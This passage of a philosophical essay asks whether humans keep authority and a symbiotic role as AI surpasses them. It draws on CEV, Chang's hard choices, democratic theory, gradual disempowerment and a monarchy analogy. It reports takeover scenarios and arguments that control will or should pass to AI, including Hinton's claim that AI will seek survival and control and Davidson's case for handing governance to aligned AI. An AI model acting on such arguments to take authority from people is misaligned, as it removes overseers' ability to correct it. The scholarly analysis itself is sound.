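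Arbital also claims that when someone calls an act right, she means roughly that an ideal version of herself would want it, one who knew all the facts, had considered all the arguments and had full self-knowledge and self-control. Her present mind fixes that meaning, so if people later came to want murder, murder would still be wrong. Saul Kripke similarly argued that the bar used to fix what "one metre" refers to could have been longer, in which case it would not have been one metre long. A standard of this kind would still apply if the people who fixed it died, though by that standard their deaths would presumably be a disaster.

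If CEV worked exactly as defined, humanity would have determined the answer without any living person having to do anything. Yudkowsky didn't want that. He guessed that people would want the AI to give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave the rest to them. Where the future depends on decisions humanity hasn't made yet, the AI should keep the options open. As people grew wiser, their actual votes would come to match their extrapolated wishes, and direct voting would take over.

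He also thought the AI shouldn't argue with people or show them its reasoning. He wanted people to invent their own philosophies, because if they got used to asking their extrapolated volition, it might one day tell them that asking it was the only method they knew. This is a serious worry because CEV extrapolates how people think and change their minds, and people who only wait for its output give it little to extrapolate. But an AI could avoid this problem by working from a record of people as they were before they stopped thinking for themselves. The other limits on CEV depend on what people would want, so if on reflection they wanted a machine to manage everything, CEV would have it do so.

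People would probably want to keep some things for themselves. A climber doesn't want a helicopter to take her to the summit, and Yudkowsky lists self-reliance among the things people treasure. So the standard could require people to take part. That would give them plenty to do, but much of it would be like chess between humans, with no computer involved. The standard would preserve symbiosis only if people also valued thinking with machines for its own sake.

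### Values made by choosing

The strongest reply to the metre-bar objection is that the standard isn't complete until people have made their choices. The philosopher Ruth Chang develops this idea in her work on hard choices.

Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose the piano owner could keep the piano and start playing again, or sell it and spend the money on learning to sail. She has thought hard about both, and neither seems better. If they were equally good, another £50 from the buyer would make selling better. But £50 doesn't settle the matter. She can compare the two lives, even though a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other.

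Chang holds that when the owner's existing reasons don't settle the choice in this way, she can create a new one by committing herself. If she commits to music, she has more reason to keep the piano than to sell it. This works only between options that are on a par, so she can't make a clearly worse option better by committing to it.

The earlier example of an owner whose answer depended on the day of the week showed only that someone may have no settled wish. Chang makes the stronger claim that neither option is better for the owner until she commits herself, so there is not yet a better option for a machine to find. The machine also can't commit on her behalf, because its commitments, if it has a will at all, would give reasons to it and not to her.

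Suppose, though, that the machine predicts with 99 per cent confidence that she would choose music. She still has not chosen it, just as a couple are not married until they marry, however sure the registrar is that they will. If the machine sends the buyer away before she has thought about it, she will own a piano but will not have committed to playing it.

A defender of Lewis's theory could answer that there is already a fact about what she *would* commit herself to under ideal conditions, and that this fact is the standard. That is plausible if every ideal version of her would choose music. But if the options are on a par, some ideal versions of her might choose music and others sailing, without either being mistaken. The dispositional theory then doesn't settle the choice. CEV allows for this, because the AI is supposed to leave options open when its predictions of what people would want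 diverge.

Chang's account is controversial. It is strange that someone could give herself a reason just by willing it, since she could presumably cancel it just as easily. John Broome instead explains hard choices as cases where it is vague which option is better, much as it can be vague whether a man is bald. If he is right, the machine still has no answer to find, but the owner's decision may be worth no more than a coin toss, which the machine could make itself. Chang's account gives people a lasting role only if some questions have no answer and a person's commitment adds something that a coin toss cannot. The second claim is the more disputed one.

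Someone who chooses a career, a friend or a cause usually comes to value it partly because she chose it, and would feel cheated to learn that a coin had chosen for her. If her having chosen it is part of what makes it good, then the second premise of the replacement argument, that the human part adds nothing, is false for choices like these. The machine can set out the options and their consequences, and the person adds a commitment that the machine can't supply. Licklider divided the work between people and computers in much the same way.

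How much of people's role this preserves depends on how many choices are of this kind. Determining which of two vaccines prevents more deaths is not such a choice, however difficult the research. The commitment may also involve little thought. Someone could let a machine do all the reasoning and then decide in a minute, which is much less than Licklider hoped people would contribute.

### A perfect model of humanity

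If a machine had a model of every living person and could predict all their judgements and choices, governments and companies could consult the models and stop asking the people themselves. Nothing of value would be lost if people matter only as a standard of what is good.

One difficulty Yudkowsky discusses is that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a person. Consulting such models would then mean creating people and asking them, so the human contribution would continue inside the machine. Designers could forbid conscious models, but this might limit how well the AI predicts individuals and bias its answers to some questions, including which models are conscious. He doubts that anyone could predict people perfectly, because chance events at the quantum scale send lives in different directions. Predictions about a whole population could still be good enough to act on.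 For instance, the AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to something on reflection.

If the models are accurate but not conscious, they would do as well as the people for many questions. If a government wants to know whether the inhabitants of a valley would come to regret a dam, a correct answer from the models is as useful as one from the inhabitants.

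Models are a poorer substitute for people when making a choice changes the person who makes it. The modelled piano owner thinks over whether to keep her piano, commits herself to music and, ten simulated years later, plays well and cannot imagine life without it. So the machine kept the real owner's piano without asking her, and after ten years she sees it only as furniture. The model correctly predicted what she would have become if she had decided for herself, but she became someone else because she never got to decide. The more often the machine relies on models instead of asking people, the more it serves the wishes of people who don't exist.

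A machine could correct for this by predicting how people develop when nobody consults them. It would then serve the real owner by selling the piano, which she doesn't care about. But it would have made her indifferent by leaving her out, and it couldn't determine from either prediction whether doing so was good.

### AI systems with values of their own

So far, only people have valued anything. Suppose an AI system comes to have interests, so that things can go well or badly for it and it cares which. According to Street's constructivism, it would have reasons of its own, whatever people thought. If Michael Smith is right, it and people would want the same things if both reasoned well. Lewis's theory defines value as what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, so whether the system's values count depends on whether "we" includes it.

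The argument's first premise is that outcomes are good only because people value them. This is hard to defend if "people" means human beings, because if valuing makes things good, it is difficult to see why only human valuing should count.

Bernard Williams defended a human point of view in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He thought that people don't have to matter to the universe to matter to one another, and that they can only ask what matters from a human standpoint. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who come to Earth and propose to manage human affairs for the best. Williams thought that if a human sided with the aliens, it would be reasonable to ask whose side that person was on.

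Peter Singer replied that people have always asked this question in wars and ethnic conflicts, to demand loyalty instead of offering an argument. He thinks preferring human beings as such is the same kind of partiality as preferring one's own race. Williams had denied the parallel. He thought people who favour their own race usually feel they need a further justification, whereas people openly give "it's a human being" as a reason and don't need to back it up.

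Williams makes a good case that people may care especially about people, and may want to run their own lives even if someone else would run them better. This doesn't show that things are good only because human beings value them. An AI with its own point of view could defend a prejudice in favor of AIs in the same way.

Arbital recommends extrapolating the wishes of only the humans now alive, because other minds might have very alien wishes. If people ought to care about those minds, on reflection they will. Another reason is that animals and distant aliens can't withdraw their support from the project. This reason would not apply to AI systems that could refuse to cooperate.

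People also might not protect such systems. Arbital considers the possibility that 90 per cent of humanity, even on reflection, would accept a world in which they could own artificial sapient beings as slaves. As a safeguard, it suggests separately extrapolating the wishes of the project's contributors and letting them reject the result with a single yes-or-no vote. If they rejected it, the AI would start again, leaving out any part of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore the welfare of others if it had the power. This is consistent with Arbital's theory that "right" refers to what the speaker's own ideal self would want, but it means that even here the wishes of humanity as a whole are not the final standard.

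If AI systems do count, their numbers become a problem. There are about eight billion people, and anyone with enough computing power could run more copies of an AI than that. If every valuer had equal weight, human wishes might soon make up a small part of the standard. A comment on Arbital's page lists alternatives, such as giving equal weight to every living person, to every creature whose wishes a machine could extrapolate, or to every human who has ever lived, or assigning weight by present influence. The commenter doubts that any of these is the obvious choice. Adding up what everyone values can't settle which weights to use, because the total depends on the weights.

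## People as the holders of authority

A household AI has no right to sell a piano without its owner's permission, however well it predicts what she would want, because her right to decide doesn't depend on how well she decides. If people hold authority over larger matters in the same way, then machines that took over setting goals, as in the fourth premise of the replacement argument, would be taking something that belongs to people. That could still happen, since people might fail to keep their authority even if they ought to keep it.

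### Why the decision might belong to people

In private matters the argument rests on autonomy, a person's right to run her own life. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own way of arranging his life is the best because it is his own, even if it is not the best in itself. English law applies this principle to medical decisions. In *Re MB* (1997), the Court of Appeal held that a competent adult may refuse treatment for any reason or none, even if she will die as a result. A surgeon therefore may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if he is right that she needs the operation.

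A patient is "competent" if she can understand the facts and weigh them, no matter how much more the surgeon understands. If competence is a fixed threshold like this, better machines don't change people's rights. But if it means being nearly as good as the best decider available, every improvement in machines weakens those rights.

Voting needs a different argument, because a vote is power over other people, and a person's right to run her own life does not give her a right to run her neighbour's. Political philosophers such as Thomas Christiano and Jeremy Waldron appeal to equality instead. They argue that people have to live under common rules but disagree about what the rules should be, and no one has a better claim than anyone else to settle the matter. Giving everyone an equal say in making a law therefore helps make it legitimate, meaning that even those who dislike it have a reason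 to obey it.

Equality alone does not rule out government by AI, because an AI that ruled everybody would set no person above another. But the subjects of an absolute king may be one another's equals and still have no say in how they live. The democratic argument against government by AI therefore also needs the claim that people have a right to govern themselves together.

### An election without voters

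In Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955), a computer questions one man, a department-store clerk from Indiana, and works out from his answers how the whole country would have voted. Suppose a country replaces its elections with a predictor that is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

That figure could mean that the predictor predicts the right winner in 99.9 per cent of contests. Britain elects members of parliament in 650 constituencies, so if the mistakes were independent, the predictor would get at least one seat wrong in about 48 per cent of general elections.

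Or it could mean that the predictor gets 99.9 per cent of individual ballots right. About six million people voted in Florida in the 2000 presidential election, and George W. Bush won the state by 537 votes. The predictor would get about 6,000 of those ballots wrong. If its errors were equally likely to favour either candidate, they would usually shift the margin by less than about 300 votes. If 55 per cent of them favoured Al Gore, they would shift it by about 1,200 votes and give him the state. The errors might well favour one candidate, since the AI models in the digital-twin studies were worse at predicting some groups of people than others.

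The 6,000 misread voters lose the most. The predictor gives their votes to someone they oppose, and they can't prove the error because they cast no ballots to compare with the prediction.

The other voters get the result they would have produced, but they lose the power to produce a different one. That loss matters even if they would never have used the power. The philosopher Philip Pettit points out that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Whoever runs the predictor would have similar power over the voters.

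Supporters of the losing candidate also have one less reason to accept defeat. In an ordinary election, their representatives can watch the count and ask for a recount. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the voting computers that some districts had used in the 2005 parliamentary election, because ordinary citizens couldn't check the essential steps without specialist knowledge. The court had no evidence that the machines had miscounted. Its objection would apply far more strongly to a predictor.

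Politicians would lose less. They would still have to please the public, or at least the predictor's model of it.

A country could avoid much of this damage. Its citizens could adopt the predictor by referendum, check its predictions by holding a real election about one time in ten, chosen at random, and keep the right to abolish it. They already leave some decisions to judges and central banks on similar terms. They would still hold the authority as long as they could take the decision back.

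### The claim that the better decider should decide

On the opposing view, any right to rule depends on the results. Plato compared democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm without having learned navigation. Richard Arneson argues that people are entitled to a share of political power only if giving it to them leads to better outcomes than the alternatives. Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), compares voters with a jury. A jury that ignored the evidence should not have the power to send a defendant to prison, and he sees no reason why citizens should have to live under laws chosen just as carelessly.

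In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, calls people selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He thinks an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably pursues the aims people intend, could govern better than people do, and that refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. He compares leaving decisions to people once such an AI exists to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

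The case for government by machine is hard to dismiss because many people defend democracy by its results. Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy has ever had a major famine. Anyone who values democracy mainly for this reason should prefer a machine that prevents famines more reliably. If government by machine would halve the number of children who die, rejecting it to preserve adults' right to vote would mean letting children die who could have been saved.

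David Estlund replies that being right doesn't make someone the boss. His reply is persuasive when people disagree about what counts as a good result. For example, a government has to decide how much liberty to give up for safety, and anyone who calls one decider "better" at this has already taken a side. The reply is less persuasive when nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as fewer deaths from flooding.

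Joseph Raz argues that a person should follow an authority if doing so would lead her to act better, by the reasons that already apply to her, than relying on her own judgement would. But he makes an exception for matters where deciding for herself is more important than deciding correctly. An AI could therefore have authority over flood defences but not over whom she marries.

The disagreement is mostly about how many decisions fall under that exception. Decisions about private life fit it best. In government, human authority would become harder to defend as the difference in results grew, though the case for it would not disappear. Davidson's comparison with a child leaves out that parents decide for a ten-year-old for only a few years and prepare her to take over, whereas people who handed government to a machine for good would never grow into the role.

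### Why institutions listen to people

Having a right doesn't guarantee the power to enforce it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose their influence even if no AI tried to seize power, a process they call gradual disempowerment. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and public support, and cultures need people to create them and pay attention to them. This gives people leverage, because workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire.

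AI would reduce that leverage gradually. A government that draws its revenue from automated companies no longer depends on its citizens' work and has less reason to represent them. It could also use AI to influence what they think and make it harder for them to organise. AI would also produce more and more of what people read and watch. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the political outcome that Kulveit and his colleagues expect as a state that works effectively but has lost its mechanisms of democratic participation.

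The changes would reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws could further reduce the need for people. Kulveit and his colleagues don't think aligning each AI with its owner would solve the problem, because many owners would be companies and states, which serve people less reliably than they appear to.

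Countries with large oil revenues provide a partial test, since their governments depend less on taxing citizens. Political scientists such as Michael Ross have found that oil wealth tends to help authoritarian governments survive. But Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, has remained one. Established institutions can evidently outlast some of the need for citizens' taxes that helped create them, though this example covers only about half a century and a country that still needed its people to work.

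#### Income without wages

Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but he doesn't think this would leave them powerless. They would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it. Kulveit replies that property and taxation both depend on a state that enforces the rules, so people would have to rely on the state even more than they do now. Davidson answers that they already rely on it completely.

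Another participant in the discussion, writing on Kulveit's behalf, gives the best reply to this. Someone who can still work won't starve if she loses her savings, but a pensioner who loses her pension might. A population that lives entirely on investments or state payments has nothing to fall back on if the state stops protecting them.

#### Which people would keep power

Davidson also doubts that *everyone* would lose power. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states, and he thinks they would see the danger and could coordinate to avoid it. If AI is aligned, he thinks all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

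Even if he is right, human authority lasts in his scenario only because a small group holds it, which is little comfort to anyone else. Under the argument from equality, everyone has a claim to a share of that authority, so this outcome would be a failure.

Kulveit thinks Davidson overestimates how much the people at the top control. He says they are often servants of the organisations they nominally run. If government AI systems were loyal to the state as an institution, he expects that officials would end up rubber-stamping the systems' decisions. If the systems were loyal to the president personally, a republic would have become a dictatorship. Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors answers that they might knowingly accept a bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for leaving their domain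 to an AI afterwards. Others would then have to make similar bargains to keep up.

#### Whether people would resist

Davidson thinks people could understand the process better and respond once it has begun, because it is gradual. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, similarly criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for including feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out feedback that would slow the process, such as organised opposition. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

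Davidson is right that societies rarely accept upheaval without a fight. But strikes and tax revolts work because somebody needs the labour and the money, so people lose their means of resistance as disempowerment advances. His advice to deal with the problem when it appears is therefore risky, since resistance would have the most force early on, while institutions still depended on people. Jedlička thinks early conflict is quite possible. He uses "social singularity" for a break in society that comes from the *expectation* of very advanced AI and could happen before such AI exists.

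People might also defend their interests by using AI themselves. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, considers a world in which everyone has a loyal AI representative. He expects companies and states to have more powerful ones and to coordinate them more easily. As an illustration, he supposes that individuals now have 60 per cent of the world's agency, and that companies and states have 20 per cent each. If AI doubled what individuals could do and multiplied what companies and states could do by ten, the individuals' share would fall to 23 per cent.

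Kulveit still thinks personal representatives would help a little, but he concludes that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. This remedy is reasonable if people can secure it early, because the state is one of the institutions he expects to stop responding to them.

### The king who signs everything

Kulveit compares humanity's possible future with the British monarch's position. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its predecessors go back to about the 13th century. The king then had a large say in customs duties and could spend the revenue, but today's king has almost no say in either.

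Constitutional monarchs have kept the forms of royal power while other people have taken over the decisions. Hazell and Morris (2020) write in *How has Monarchy survived in the era of Modern Democracy?* that these monarchs have little choice but to approve the hundreds of government documents that reach them. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, but the crown kept influence over appointments for much longer. In 1886 Queen Victoria stopped William Gladstone from making Hugh Childers his war secretary, which no monarch could do now.

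A commenter on Davidson's post objects that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. Later kings, the commenter argues, gave way peacefully because they knew what might happen if they refused. By this account, the equivalent would be AI systems seizing some countries by force while the rest surrendered. This is a fair objection to using the monarchy as evidence that power can be lost unnoticed, but the example still shows that someone can keep a country's highest title, and continue to sign its official documents, after losing nearly all the power that came with the position.

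Another commenter describes a mechanism closer to Kulveit's. Medieval kings depended on powerful lords, who needed a royal court to settle their disputes but could remove a king who became too unpopular. Once kings tried to rule absolutely, that justification for the crown no longer held. An office can therefore lose its power because others no longer need what it provides.

Constitutional monarchs keep some influence. A contributor to Cato Unbound argues that they are not apolitical, and gives the example of Elizabeth II leaking her discontent with Margaret Thatcher's government, especially over apartheid in South Africa. But this influence depends on whether others choose to listen.

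Hazell and Morris stress that monarchs stay in office only as long as the public supports them. They list four in the past century or so who abdicated after losing that support, or their government's, including Edward VIII in 1936 and Juan Carlos in 2014. The British public could abolish the monarchy but has so far preferred to keep it. If humanity held a similar position in a society run by machines, it would keep that position only as long as whoever had the real power had some reason to continue seeking formal human approval.

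### What developers and researchers said in 2025 and 2026

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, describes human authority as permanent. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he proposes AI that far exceeds human performance in particular fields but remains subordinate and controllable, with humanity "in the driving seat, always". A companion article for Project Syndicate, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), uses the word "forever". His position doesn't depend on people remaining better than AI at the work. He expects AI to diagnose patients at an expert level within a few years, and reports that a Microsoft system solved 85 per cent of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with at most about 20 per cent for doctors.

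His "always" is an aim, and he doesn't claim to know how to achieve it. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could control a system designed to become ever more intelligent than they are. Every company and government would have to keep such systems under control constantly and forever. He also concedes that developers of less safe systems might make faster progress.

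In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out how it wants its AI model Claude to behave (Fortune, 2026). In it, Anthropic tells Claude to give the highest priority to not undermining human oversight "during the current phase of development". Training is still imperfect, so a model may have harmful values or mistaken beliefs that nobody intended, and people need to be able to notice and correct them.

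This reason concerns reliability, and it would weaken if people found good ways to verify an AI's values. Anthropic might still want oversight at that point, since there may be other reasons to keep it. This oversight is also narrower than a right to set all the goals. Claude should not actively undermine people with the proper authority to check AI systems, for example when they tell it to stop an action, but the company says this doesn't mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic.

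Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, doesn't think people can stay in charge by dominating AI. He told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that intelligent AI systems would soon want to stay alive and gain more control. According to Fortune (2025), he said that the only model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He argued that AI will replace people if it doesn't parent them, so developers should give it something like a maternal instinct.

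TechCentral.ie reports that Hinton was still comparing AI to a mother in a Canadian radio interview in February 2026. He argued that we need AI mothers and not AI assistants, because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". A baby can influence its mother by crying, but it can't dismiss or overrule her. Hinton wants to preserve AI's concern for people and is willing to give up their authority over it. His comparison leaves out that babies grow up, and the article calls it sexist for treating care and self-sacrifice as feminine.

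Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), argued in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that control will inevitably pass to AI or to technologically enhanced people. His reasons are that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will figure out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose whether to regard these successors as their offspring and be proud of them.

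The last step of Sutton's argument is the weakest, because the most intelligent people in a country seldom run it, and institutions have often kept very capable people under control. But those people were only slightly more intelligent than the people who controlled them, and they couldn't copy themselves.

These statements show that prominent people in the field mean different things by a good future with advanced AI, and that only some of them include human authority in it. None of the statements is good evidence about what will happen, and Suleyman and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in reassuring the public.

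### Whether setting the goals is still symbiosis

If people kept the final say over society's goals while machines did all the work of finding out how to achieve them, the arrangement would probably not be a symbiosis under the definitions in Licklider's 1960 paper. Both partners in a symbiosis contribute to the thinking, but these people would supply only the direction and the criterion, which is even less than the operator of a mechanically extended man supplied. This is an inference, because Licklider never discussed a machine that thinks better than people at everything and still takes its goals from them.

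The classification is a little awkward, because the machines in North's examples extended an arm or an eye, while these would do nearly all the thinking. Another of Licklider's remarks may fit better. He notes that any man-made system is in a sense meant to help someone, who may be outside it, and then turns to the operator within it. A citizen who votes on broad aims every few years and otherwise receives the results is more like a customer outside the system than an operator within it.

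A lasting human role in setting values could therefore preserve human rule but not symbiosis, and Suleyman's proposal could have this result. Hinton's proposal would preserve care for people but give up both human rule and symbiosis.

One could reply that people and machines might work out the goals together, which would be symbiosis in the full sense. Licklider wanted computers to help formulate problems, and he quoted Henri Poincaré's remark that the question is not "What is the answer?" but "What is the question?" He also wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague whose abilities supplemented their own, and this could include thinking about goals as well as means.

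Suppose a town has to decide what to do with a harbour that its fishing fleet no longer uses. A machine draws up a plan for housing, and the residents reject it. While explaining why, they realise that they value the harbour as a place where people from different parts of town meet. The machine then suggests a use that nobody had considered, which makes them ask whether visitors should be welcome too. Neither the residents nor the machine could have stated the goal at the start.

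This reply succeeds if the residents really contribute to the result. They might not if the machine could have predicted the whole discussion, or if it steered them towards a conclusion it had already reached. Because the machine is so much more intelligent than they are, they would find it hard to tell its help from persuasion. Their contribution is most secure if the town faces one of Ruth Chang's hard choices, which the residents would have to settle by committing to an option themselves.

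The residents' small share of the work would not matter, since Licklider wanted machines to take over most of what he spent his own working hours doing.

However, shared deliberation would not guarantee that people kept their authority. The British king still meets the prime minister regularly, and has what Walter Bagehot described in 1867 as the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. Machines could consult people in the same way about what is worth doing, learn something each time, and then make the decision themselves.
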